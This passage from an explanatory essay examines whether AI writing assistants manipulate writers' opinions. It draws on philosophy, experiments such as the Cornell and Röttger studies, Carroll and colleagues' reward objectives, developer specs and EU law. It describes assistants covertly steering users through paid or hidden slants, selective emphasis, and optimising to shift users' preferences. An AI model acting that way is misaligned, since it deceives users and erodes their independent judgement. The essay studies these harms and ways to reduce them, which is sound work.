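| Same suggestions from an unnoticed leaning | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Unclear |
| Editor changes "probably" to "clearly" | Manipulative only if he hides the change | Manipulative if he thinks "clearly" overstates the case | Manipulative if he exploits her inattention | Manipulative if he cares only that she approves it |
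| Tutor's questions lead to a new view | Not manipulative if his purpose is plain | Not manipulative if he thinks his questions give a fair view | Not manipulative if they help her to weigh the matter | Not manipulative if he chose them to show her reasons |

The secretly set autocomplete comes closest to being unanimously judged manipulative. Even if the mother's opinion doesn't change at all, Susser and colleagues would call it a manipulative practice that failed. They think targeting makes manipulation worse, so an assistant that tailored its arguments to each writer's weaknesses would be worse than one that gave everyone the same arguments.

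The accounts differ most on the unnoticed leaning. The mother reads the same words as in the first case and may change her mind just as much. But no one is trying to influence her, so it isn't manipulation on an account that requires intention. On the indifference view, the answer is unclear. If the assistant's function is to get suggestions accepted, it aims to affect writers, and that aim need not involve revealing reasons to them. If its function is to predict what the writer was going to say, it hardly aims to influence her. "Bias" seems the better word for this case. The leaning can still be harmful, and a firm that could easily have tested for it may deserve blame for negligence.

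If the writer approves the editor's version of her letter without rereading it, her expressed opinion has changed but her attitude has not, and her readers will think she is surer than she is. Whether the editor also manipulated her depends on how he got her approval. If he marked the change and she accepted it, her decision was informed, though Klenk would still ask whether he cared if she had any reason to say "clearly". Approval alone shows little, because writers often accept a draft without editing it, as the British writers did.

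The tutor changes her view completely, yet on most readings he is the least manipulative of the four. The size of a shift in someone's attitude is therefore very little help in judging whether manipulation caused it. The verdict would change if the tutor knew that wealthy families pay for test coaching, considered this a serious objection, and avoided the subject because it would weaken his case. He would then be trying to keep her from attending to something he thinks relevant, which is manipulative on Noggle's account. If she took him to be even-handed, his influence would also be hidden. A chatbot that asks questions should be judged in the same way, though the intention to avoid a subject might be its operator's.

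On most of these accounts, whether a slant is manipulative depends on whether somebody chose it or knowingly kept it, and on whether the writer could recognise it as a slant. A slant that is both deliberate and concealed is fairly clearly manipulative. But a campaign might offer its supporters a writing tool that openly argues for its candidate. That slant is deliberate but not concealed, so whether the tool is manipulative depends on how it treats the writer's reasons.

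Philosophers have not resolved the remaining differences. Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on manipulation in 2025, and the Journal of Practical Ethics planned a 2026 issue around a debate between them. Cohen denies that manipulation has a precise definition. He thinks that influences resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary between what counts and what doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests that for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that provoked the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable.

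### Whether disclosure removes the wrong

In the second Cornell experiment of 2026, participants who learned of the assistant's bias changed their views as much as those who did not. This complicates the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which implies that telling people about the influence should end the manipulation. Carroll and colleagues argue along these lines that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it, and they would call it coercion if she does not.

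This is awkward for the hidden-influence account. Susser and colleagues consider a smoker sufficiently aware if he knows who printed the warning and roughly why. If the same standard applies to writing, the influence stopped being manipulation once participants saw the notice, even though it affected their opinions just as much. One could answer that participants knew about the bias in general but could not see it at work in their own essays. That may well be true, but this answer requires more awareness than the smoker example does.

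Klenk describes a similar case. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children, starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Klenk thinks the advertisers manipulate her even though they hide nothing from her. On his account, disclosure can't stop influence from being manipulative, because it doesn't change how the advertisers, or the operators of a writing assistant, chose their method. Noggle agrees at least that a person can know someone is playing on her emotions and still be manipulated.

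However, people still changing their minds after a warning doesn't prove that they were manipulated. Some of the assistant's arguments may have been good, and a good argument remains good even when it comes from a biased source. A participant who had never considered how universities compare grades had no reason to dismiss that point after learning who had set up the software.

Disclosure can make consent possible, depending on its content. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. A notice that suggestions "may be biased" leaves the objective hidden, while one that says "a testing company pays for these suggestions" reveals it. A writer who reads the second notice can switch the assistant off, or keep it on because she wants the best case for testing. Consent also requires a real alternative, so an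 employee whose only email program comes with a slanted assistant has given little consent by reading the notice.

Disclosure to the writer does not help her readers. They see a letter from a mother of two teenagers and cannot tell that a testing company chose its arguments.

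## Which of a writer's views should an assistant serve when writing helps to form them?

There is probably no single view that an assistant should always serve. A writer's view can change as she writes, with or without software. An assistant could serve the view she started with, the view she ended with, the one she would have reached alone, or the one she would hold if she were better informed, but each leads to bad results in some case. Judging how her view changed avoids some of these problems, but someone still has to decide which kinds of change are acceptable.

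### Opinions that form during writing

A developer who instructs an assistant to preserve a writer's opinion assumes that she has one. Research on decisions suggests that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, bases this partly on experiments in which two ways of asking should produce the same answer but don't. In the classic example, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures produce different orderings. The mother from the first example rated her support for standardized testing at 4 out of 5, but she might have sounded less keen if asked whether she trusted tests more than teachers' grades. A developer who measures her opinion in order to protect it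 may help create it. This is presumably less of a problem for views that people have held and defended for years.

The philosopher Charles Taylor describes a similar difficulty with self-knowledge in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*. He argues that people can deceive themselves about their feelings, yet becoming clear about oneself "changes the object known". Suppose a father feels uneasy about his son's exams and can't say why. If an assistant offers "these tests are unfair to poorer children", his unease may turn into a political objection. If it offers "my son is exhausted", he may end up worried only about his son. Either sentence could help settle what he thinks, but on Taylor's account one of them could still misrepresent him, however well it reads.

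Research on writing suggests the same. In the 1980s, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished knowledge-telling, in which a writer retrieves what she knows and puts it into words, from knowledge-transforming, in which she checks her ideas against what the text has to achieve and changes them as a result. In *The Work of Writing*, Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) add a third process, knowledge-constituting. In their model, a writer's understanding of a subject is a pattern of connections built up by all her experience, much like a neural network. She can't look this understanding up, so she has to produce a sentence, which captures only part of it. Writing that part down suppresses it, and the next sentence draws on what remains.

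One study participant was writing about whether dependence on computers and the internet was a good development. She listed good and bad effects, asked whether people should ban the internet, and answered no. Then she remembered an alcohol industry slogan about drinking in moderation and tried applying it to health insurers and online games. After that, she concluded that people should enjoy the internet in moderation, made this her title, and deleted the paragraphs that had led her there. If she had given her two lists to a chatbot and asked for an essay, it would have given her a conclusion before she had reached her own.

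On this model, an inline assistant might also do most harm just after a writer has written down her main point. Galbraith proposed that ideas that contradict the point can surface then, and a suggestion that fills the next pause with more support for it might keep them from surfacing at all. Nobody appears to have tested this with an assistant, but there is some evidence for the underlying process. In a 2004 study by Klein, students wrote explanations of simple science demonstrations. Of those whose explanations improved, a substantial minority wrote down an explanation and immediately rejected it, without any explicit reasoning in between.

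Some people do this thinking in notes rather than full sentences. In a 1992 experiment by Galbraith, people who tend to adapt what they express to the situation came up with more new ideas when they made notes than when they wrote an essay. People who don't adapt much had few new ideas after making notes and many after writing an essay. An assistant that drafts from notes might therefore do the first group little harm but take over the stage at which the second group works out what it thinks. But most of this research comes from Galbraith and his colleagues, who measured understanding by asking writers to rate their own. Galbraith and Baaijen also accept that ordinary problem-solving might explain the results.

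In their model, the underlying connections change slowly and stay the same during a single writing session. If that is right, the writer has connections that an assistant could preserve, although she couldn't report them in advance as an opinion.

### The view before writing and the view after

The student writing about the internet had only two lists for a view before starting. Even a writer with a definite opinion may not want an assistant to hold her to it. One example is the would-be poet who comes to hate the life his assistant encouraged. Carroll and colleagues adapted him from a different case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's narrator wanted above all to be a poet between the ages of 7 and 24, and wanted this even if he should later stop wanting it. The desire then faded, although he never decided that poetry mattered less. Parfit thinks most of us would find it hard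 to believe that this past desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

Parfit treats desires that rest on value judgements separately. Someone who loses such a desire because she no longer thinks its object worth wanting can rationally ignore it, unless she regards her change of mind as a corruption. So if a writer stops supporting standardized tests because she has come to think them unjust, she has no reason to give her old support any weight in her next letter. An assistant that kept nudging her drafts back towards it would be serving a view she has rejected. But if she later decides that she had given in to fashionable opinion, she should give the old view more weight again. Knowing her initial view isn't enough to tell which of these has happened.

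Asking the writer afterwards which views she prefers is not much better, because an assistant judged by her final preferences scores better if it converts her. Parfit's discussion of belief helps to explain why her approval is a weak safeguard. Nobody can sincerely say "testing helps schools, but I don't believe that it does". A person can say this kind of thing about what she used to believe or may believe one day, but her present belief always looks correct to her. So if the only check is whether she agrees with the result, almost any successful persuasion will pass.

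The view a writer reports just after writing may also be temporary. Simon (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people were making a decision returned to where they started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. People may form preferences to help them make a decision, then drop those preferences afterwards. By contrast, Higgins and Rholes found that the impressions of people who had written a slanted message had moved further after two weeks. Until someone follows up with the participants in a co-writing experiment, we can't tell which pattern applies. If views fade, an assistant that learned from the writer's approval at the end of a session would be learning an opinion she might not hold later that day.

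A developer could avoid choosing between the two by scoring each suggestion according to what the writer wants at that moment and ignoring everything that comes later. This is the myopic objective in the paper by Carroll and colleagues. It has the usual weaknesses of short-term objectives, such as favouring misleading headlines, and an assistant using it would still encourage the would-be poet, because the ambition is real at the time.

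### The view she would have reached alone

Scoring an assistant by what the writer would have thought without it allows for the fact that people change their minds. In the notation of the dynamic-reward model (θ for a person's cognitive state, R_θ for her scores in it), the natural-shifts objective adds up, over all steps t,

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no assistant) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Each action's score is the average of the scores that the writer's possible selves would give it, weighted by how likely she would have been to become each one without the assistant. Suppose that, without the assistant, a writer would have a 70 percent chance of ending up in favour of testing and a 30 percent chance of ending up against it. If a supporter would give a favourable sentence 10 points and an opponent would give it −10, the sentence scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. Persuading her doesn't change the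 weights, so the assistant gains nothing by making her easier to please.

The assistant may persuade her anyway. If silence scores 0 and a critical sentence scores −4, the highest-scoring policy is to suggest favourable sentences every time, which might raise her chance of supporting tests from 70 to 90 percent. The objective goes wrong with the poet for a different reason. Left alone, he keeps his ambition and never acts on it, so his natural self remains the ambitious one and the assistant scores best by encouraging him.

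A view formed alone can also be worse than one formed with help. Someone who misreads a table of exam results may conclude that her children's school is failing. An assistant that pointed out the mistake would move her away from the view she would have reached by herself, but few people would want it to keep quiet. Carroll and colleagues object more generally that a system following the natural-shifts objective gives up on helping people improve beyond what they would have managed anyway.

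It is also unclear what "alone" means. The researchers accept that the do-nothing policy is hard to define in practice. In their example about misleading headlines, they treat ordinary news as the default and call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A writer without an assistant might search the web, phone her sister or give up. If she has used assistants for years, they have already influenced her unaided view.

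A stricter objective allows only policies that leave the probability of every sequence of the user's cognitive states exactly as it would be without the system, and picks the one that she scores highest as she goes along. A writing assistant could presumably still correct spelling, but it could not show her an argument that had any chance of changing her mind, which rules out the tutor from the evening class. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

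Yet this condition can also allow influence that most people would find objectionable. Suppose a writer would be equally likely to finish for or against testing if she wrote on her own. An assistant that tossed a coin and then pushed her as hard as it could towards whichever side came up would leave those probabilities unchanged, provided that the changes came at the same point in her writing. Her opinion would depend entirely on the coin. The way she came to hold it is wrong, but a rule that covers only the probability of each outcome would not exclude it.

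### The view she would hold on informed reflection

Perhaps an assistant should serve the views the writer would hold if she knew the facts, had time to think and was calm. The matching objective, privileged reward, treats one cognitive state as the correct one and scores everything from that state. Ideal observer theory, a long-standing version of this idea in philosophy, evaluates things as a fully informed and impartial person would. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

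This standard handles the misread table correctly, but nobody can put a writer into the ideal state and ask her what she believes. Roderick Firth, who defended the theory, thought an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Someone therefore has to guess what the writer would conclude, and a firm that believes in standardized testing will tend to guess that a well-informed mother would believe in it too. Even perfect information might not produce one answer, because two parents could agree on every fact about testing and still disagree about how much stress in children is acceptable for the sake of comparable grades.

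Carroll and colleagues also argue that no general formula can identify the right state. Bob and the tired woman with the exercise app have identical numbers, but many people would trust Bob's original self and the woman's later one. If a system might have to serve either of them, any rule based only on the numbers must get one of them wrong. A developer could settle two cases by hand, but a writing assistant has to handle letters about school tests, divorces, pension reform and everything else people write about.

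Favoring one state of a person doesn't even guarantee that he will stay in it. If the developer decides that the would-be poet's ambition reflects his true self, the assistant will encourage him to write, and he will come to reject that ambition.

### Change that every version of her would accept

If no single version of a person can be trusted with the decision, every version could have a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if the person, in every cognitive state they could reach, would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. The last of their eight objectives is to choose an unambiguously desirable policy that can't be improved for one state without making it worse for another. Of the eight, only this one never leaves any version of the person worse off, by that version's own scores, than if the system didn't exist.

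A single strong objection can block a policy. Each step at which Bob sees conspiracy theories leaves his original self 110 points worse off than doing nothing would, so that self vetoes even one such step. The converted Bob would much prefer to see the theories, but his preference can't change the result. The test compares each policy with doing nothing, so doing nothing always passes. The tired woman's original self vetoes the nudge for the same reason that Bob's vetoes the theories.

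The table shows what the five objectives recommend for Bob and the poet.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | The would-be poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | The person at that moment, one step at a time | Do nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would probably have become alone | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Constrained | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing |
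| Privileged | One chosen self | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen |
| Acceptable to every version | Every self he could become | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The test gives a veto to the writer in every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, including states she may never reach. If an assistant could persuade her to become a zealot for either side, the zealots' scores count too, and they may object to any sentence that helps their opponents. A more persuasive assistant may therefore have fewer acceptable things to say. In four of the paper's five worked examples, only the default action passes. In the fifth, the test allows the system to persuade a man to aim for more water each day by making him anxious about dehydration, and the researchers found it hard to judge whether that was desirable.

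The test could also be too lenient with a writing assistant, because it compares total scores. Suppose that every version of a writer values a spelling correction at 1 point, and that an argument for testing lowers the score of the version most hostile to testing by 3. Four corrections and one argument leave that version 1 point better off than no assistant would, so the package passes because the corrections offset the slant. A developer could apply the test to each suggestion separately, but then the argument would fail, and so would an argument against testing if a version that strongly supports testing disliked it enough. The assistant could then correct spelling but would have to stay silent on everything else.

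### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann, a researcher who works on AI alignment, argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. That work and *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) both argue that values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. An assistant that never persuades a writer of anything still fails Ammann's requirement if its silence keeps her from changing the opinion she held in September for good reasons.

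On this approach, the new opinion alone doesn't show whether the change was legitimate. People often change their values because they have thought something through or learned something new, which seems unobjectionable, whereas being deceived into a change does not. Ammann tentatively connects legitimacy to self-determination, roughly the extent to which the person directs the change herself, but doesn't treat this as the whole answer.

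A writer's own instructions can conflict, so they don't always settle which of her views an assistant should serve. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A writer might similarly ask an assistant to stop her from toning down her criticism of a powerful employer, and then want to tone it down the night before publication. To help her properly, the assistant would have to know whether she had found an error or lost her nerve.

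Philosophers' accounts of autonomy offer some ways to separate such cases. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Taylor explains in *What is human agency?* that Frankfurt took the second kind to be essential to being a person. If the writer wants to soften the article but wishes she were braver, the assistant has a reason to ask whether she is sure. But an influence that changes what someone wants can also change what she wants to want. After enough one-sided suggestions, a writer might support testing and be pleased that she does.

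On historical accounts of autonomy, therefore, whether an attitude is autonomous depends on how a person acquired it as well as whether she now endorses it. In one common version, an attitude is not autonomous if, thinking clearly, she would reject the way she came to hold it. This correctly rules out views formed by the coin-tossing assistant, since few people would accept a coin toss as a reason for their politics. It allows views formed with the tutor, because the pupil can go back over the questions that changed her mind and find that they still seem good.

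The formal model can't express this directly because its reward functions score actions and their results, but not changes from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score those changes too. A writer could then give a high score to changing her mind after reading the best case on each side, and a low score to changing it because someone hid one side's case from her.

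Someone would still have to decide which version of the writer gives those scores. But her possible selves may agree more easily on which methods of influence are acceptable than on whether tests are good for schools. The version that supports tests and the version that opposes them could both object to a testing company's hidden instruction, just as two opposing campaigns can agree on how to count the votes. Agreement isn't guaranteed, because a zealot might not care how she was converted. An assistant that followed rules about methods could still do more than correct spelling.

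The hardest judgement is still what counts as a fair way to change someone's mind. People disagree about this, especially when the persuasion involves emotion or leaves things out to save space. Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should take priority. A good editor, for example, can argue with a writer for hours without making the article any less the writer's own.

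### A writer who is glad to have been persuaded

Suppose a teacher who has always opposed standardized testing writes an article about it with an assistant. By the end she supports testing and says she is glad the assistant changed her mind. By her new view the assistant helped her, though she would have disagreed when she started. If she would have remained opposed when writing alone, the constrained objective rules out changing her mind. Her former self would probably have vetoed the change too. These assessments would be the same whether or not she had good reasons for her new view.

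Her gladness could have come about in two ways. In one, the assistant showed her that teachers in her district had given very different grades for similar work, she looked up the figures, and it also gave her the strongest counterargument it could find. In the other, it suggested only favourable points, because a testing company had paid for them. She might praise the assistant in the same words either way, so her approval doesn't show how she came to give it. The same is true of the British writers who preferred an AI paragraph to their own.

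Her gladness would be better evidence if it lasted after she learned more about what had happened. Someone could tell her who had chosen the suggestions and why, show her the arguments that the assistant left out, and ask her some weeks later whether she was still glad. In the Cornell experiment, people who learned that their assistant was biased kept their new opinions, but a notice about bias doesn't include the other side's arguments.

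A writer who opposed tests might come to support them while writing with an assistant. If she then hears the other side and is still glad she changed her mind, there is little reason to doubt that the view is hers. She may still be wrong about testing, and the assistant's influence may not have worn off, but other people's opinions meet no higher standard. If she goes back to opposing tests, the assistant probably changed her mind by keeping things from her.

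She might also hear both sides and still think that tests are fairer than grades, but be angry rather than glad that a company arranged for her to think so. It would be reasonable both to keep the view and to be angry. The opinion is now her own because she has examined her reasons for it, but the company still wronged her by hiding half of the argument when she first made up her mind. A developer who looked only at her final opinion would wrongly credit the assistant for her later reflection.

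A change in her views can also be legitimate even if she isn't grateful for it. If the assistant had shown her, fairly and with evidence, that a method she had used for twenty years didn't help her pupils, she might have wished she had never asked. But she would have had no good reason to reject the way she learned it.

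## What keeps an assistant from steering a writer, and how well does it work?

The most effective remedy in experiments so far removes about half the extremity that AI adds to a writer's opinion, but writers like the resulting drafts less. Warnings have had little effect. Developers publish rules against manipulation, but OpenAI's rules give companies that build writing tools on its models considerable freedom to choose a slant. EU law mostly addresses harms more serious than a changed opinion.

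### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI says steering can include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis, and leaving out viewpoints. The model also must not pursue revenue for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but the main changes concerned other matters, such as teenagers and questions with false premises.

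These rules might stop the mother's assistant from arguing only for standardized testing, depending on where the slant came from. If the model had learned to change writers' minds because writers who agree with it accept more suggestions, it would have an agenda of its own. If it had picked up the slant from its training texts, it would have no such goal, and the rule against agendas might not apply. OpenAI also wants its models to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly. That does count against an accidental slant, but it is only a default that users and developers can change.

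In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer, meaning a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models, tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and adds that some intentional deception violates its separate usage policies. Philosophers most readily call a slant manipulative when a developer has chosen it and users can't see it, yet a model that followed this example would present that slant.

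ChatGPT users have more protection. Where they expect objectivity, the model must not let other companies' customisations introduce biases that could undermine their ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI also promises, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden messages in ChatGPT. Someone who writes in another company's email program has to rely on that company and on OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation at scale, but it would probably have to enforce this by checking on developers, since a model that sees only an instruction can't easily tell whether users know about it.

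Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) focuses more on how Claude influences people. Claude should change beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, should not exploit psychological weaknesses, and should encourage independent thinking. Companies that build on Claude can adjust its behaviour in many ways, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests. These rules may still allow a one-sided assistant whose suggestions are all true, although they look stricter than OpenAI's treatment of developers. Such an assistant does use evidence and argument, and it isn't obvious that supporting standardized tests is against the mother's interests.

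Anthropic mostly prefers broad principles to fixed rules. Its document *Claude's new constitution* concedes that rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. The loss of testability matters for writing assistants because a researcher can easily check whether a model refused to write an essay, but would have more trouble checking whether it respected someone's independent thinking.

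### When the user asks for one side

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their models to write one-sided essays on request. If a user wants an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, OpenAI expects its model to write it and treats a refusal as a violation. Anthropic does not regard a persuasive essay as a lie, because the user knows that Claude is arguing a case and not stating its own view. Claude may add a note saying so.

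OpenAI is stricter about political persuasion aimed at particular people. The model may write a speech explaining why a candidate is the best choice, but not a letter designed to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. It also should not tailor political persuasion to the user, even if the user asks. In one example, a 41-year-old father wants the model to argue him out of voting for a candidate. The model should offer relevant information and the general case for the opponent rather than tailor its argument to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

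It makes sense to allow one-sided essays, since the writer has chosen the side herself and may need the essay for a debate or a campaign. But if arguing for a position makes people believe it more, she may end up more convinced than she intended. She already knows the essay is one-sided because she asked for it that way, so a note pointing this out gives her no new information. The assistant would probably help her more by offering the best objection once the essay is finished.

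These documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully meet its specification. In tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, one of these models was among those whose edits leaned in particular directions despite an instruction to preserve the writer's meaning.

### Warning the writer

Telling people that their assistant was biased did not protect their attitudes in the Cornell experiment. Röttger and colleagues tested whether warnings would at least make writers more careful about the text. Their 669 participants followed the main study's procedure, but all except a control group had to dismiss a pop-up message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. One group read that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, the two changes that earlier participants had disliked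 most. Another read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and a third read about all four changes.

The control group edited 23.1 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 57.8 percent of cases. None of the messages changed either figure significantly. Each group had 150 to 190 writers, and each writer handled three paragraphs, so chance alone could easily produce a five-percentage-point difference in the editing rate. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely.

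Röttger and colleagues conclude that measures aimed at users cannot stop unwelcome distortions from spreading. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested only general warnings about what AI tends to do, not warnings about what it had done to the writer's own paragraph. A writer who took the warning seriously would still have had to find the sentence that overstated her view, and she might have assumed that her paragraph was an exception.

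### Instructing the model

In another study, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to fix the models' drafts. The models worked from bullet points, the input that had led them to add the most extremity in the main study. Each writer received one ordinary draft, one from a model given an extra instruction, and one that a separate program had selected from several candidates. Another 2,543 people rated the results.

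The extra 113-word instruction contained a warning that AI drafts make people seem more extreme, which most writers dislike, and a request not to distort the writer's stance. On a 100-point scale, ordinary drafts made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did, compared with 6.2 points for drafts written with the instruction. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and even if it is real, the instruction removed only about a sixth of the exaggeration.

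If a writer's bullet points don't show how strongly she holds her view, no instruction can make up for that. A model might do better if it received her rating as well as her reasons. The instruction Tsirtsis and colleagues used did not remove the bias in their tests either. It may have prevented some of it, but they did not test the models without the instruction to find out.

Removing an instruction can work better than adding one. To find out why Grok's explanations on X supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, Tsirtsis and colleagues removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. When they removed the guideline to challenge mainstream narratives, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

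An outsider could audit a writing assistant the same way, but only if the company published its instructions, as X did. The method also can't remove a leaning the model learned in training.

### Choosing the most faithful draft

The selected drafts came from a method that Röttger and colleagues call reranking. They used readers' ratings from the main study to train two reward models. The first predicts where readers will place a writer on an issue, from 0 to 100, after reading a given paragraph. The second uses the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would have placed her after reading a paragraph she wrote herself. The writing model produces several drafts, and the program picks the one whose predicted rating from the first model is closest to the second model's prediction.

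The program compares distances from the neutral midpoint of 50. Let p be the predicted stance of a draft and q the predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph. The draft's added extremity is

δ = |p − 50| − |q − 50|

The program chooses the draft with the lowest penalty, which is 0.688 × δ if the draft is more extreme than the writer and 0.448 × |δ| if it is more moderate. The first weight is higher because more writers had objected to seeming too extreme than to seeming too moderate.

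Suppose the writer's own paragraph would have placed her at 70. A draft at 82 is 12 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 8.3. A draft at 57 is 13 points too moderate and gets a penalty of 5.8, so the program picks it, even though it is one point further from her position. A draft at 30 would get no penalty, because it is as far from the midpoint of 50 as she is, but on the other side. Such drafts are probably rare, since the model writes from her reasons, but a commercial version should check for them.

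Reranking reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9 to 48.8 percent. The selected drafts also produced smaller gains than ordinary drafts in the qualities writers liked, by about 27 percent for perceived confidence and clarity and 17 percent for apparent knowledge. Readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear, so a program that avoids extreme drafts will often reject confident and clear ones too.

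Röttger and colleagues worry that developers will have little incentive to offer less distorting assistants if users like them less. That is an obstacle for a company that measures success by how many drafts people accept. But a writer who rejects a draft and uses her own paragraph loses little, and her readers get a more accurate idea of what she thinks. If everyone published the version they preferred, and the AI drafts they chose were typical, ordinary drafts would add an average of 4.4 points of extremity to what people published (0.589 × 7.4), and selected drafts would add 1.7 (0.488 × 3.4). That is a drop of about 60 percent, partly because fewer people would use the AI version.

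The method is less reliable for any one writer. In tests, the reward model's estimate of the stance in a writer's own paragraph was off by an average of 9.3 points, which is more than the distortion the method has to correct. These errors partly cancel out over hundreds of people, but a particular writer might still receive a draft that misstates her view. An assistant could reduce the problem by asking her what her view is.

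### Changing how people write with the assistant

A company could also change when the assistant offers help and what kind. The experiments described so far provide only indirect evidence about such designs, because none of them randomly assigned writers to either one of the designs below or an ordinary assistant.

An assistant could stay off until the writer has written a draft. She would then work out her position without suggestions, and the model would have a full paragraph to work from, which roughly halved the distortion in the main study by Röttger and colleagues. But everyone in that study wrote a paragraph first, and most still preferred the AI version and left it unedited, so writing first doesn't stop people from adopting an overstated draft. It might still protect their attitudes, which the study did not measure afterwards. It could also make them cling to a view they had only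 just put into words, and it removes much of the convenience people want from an assistant.

**Suggestions on request.** Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed received suggestions before they had finished their own thought. If the assistant waited for them to ask, they could finish the thought first, and they would probably see fewer suggestions, and so fewer slanted ones. But a slanted suggestion can still influence a writer who asks for it. The students in Bangladesh asked their chatbot for help and wrote every word of the final text themselves, and the biased version still affected what they wrote about men and women.

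**Several stances side by side.** When the mother pauses after "I think these tests are useful because", the assistant could show one ending that supports testing, one that qualifies her claim and one that raises an objection. This should steer her less towards any one side. It might do less for a writer who hears only her own side, because people accept or reject a suggestion mainly based on whether they agree with it. The designer also has to choose which stances to show. OpenAI's standard is to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, which is sensible for a question about vaccines but leaves a lot to the designer's judgement on school tests. Three endings also take longer to read than one, and a hurried writer may take the first.

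If an assistant asks questions such as "What would replace the tests?" instead of suggesting sentences, the writer has to come up with her own answers. Developers can already build something similar. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets the model up as a maths tutor that gives only hints, and it keeps to this when a student demands the full solution. But questions can steer too, because they raise topics just as suggestions do. An assistant that asked only about the advantages of testing could encourage biased scanning, so its designers would have to check its questions for balance as carefully as they would check suggested text.

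An assistant could mark where its edits change a writer's stance. After rewriting a letter, it could highlight that "probably" had become "clearly" and offer to change it back. Unlike the general warnings that failed, this would show the writer how her own text had changed. When the assistant writes a draft from her notes, it could tell her that readers would probably place her view at 84, though she had put it at 70.

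The reward models that Röttger and colleagues trained could supply such estimates, but not very precisely. The model that judges finished paragraphs was wrong by about 6 points on average. A tool could use it to flag every draft that seemed at least 10 points more extreme than the writer intended. If the errors follow a bell curve, the tool would wrongly flag about one in ten faithful drafts and miss half of the drafts that overstated the writer's view by exactly 10 points. People would learn to ignore it if it raised too many false alarms. Marking is also harder with inline completion because there is no earlier version to compare with.

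A writer might look at the marks and keep the stronger wording anyway. That would be better than accepting it unread, because she would have chosen it herself. But readers would still get the stronger version, and writing it under her own name might still make her believe it more.

### What EU law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others.

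A writing assistant with a secret paid slant might count as purposefully deceptive, but one with an unnoticed leaning probably would not. The other conditions are harder to meet. Article 5 is about decisions, so publishing a post or casting a vote might qualify, but a higher rating in a survey would not. The Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly in terms of physical or psychological health and financial interests. A mother who supports standardized testing a little more firmly than before has suffered no such harm. The preamble also mentions harms that build up over time, but it would be hard to show that thousands of slightly altered posts had seriously harmed anyone.

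Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss Article 5, but they argue that the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and the rest of the AI Act leave a gap. The table summarises their reading.

| Provision | What it covers | Why it may not apply to a slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | There is an exception for text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for |
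| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of how providers tested a general-purpose model, and of its limitations | It is unclear whether providers must test for directional bias |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks from the largest models | Biased edits probably don't count as a systemic risk |
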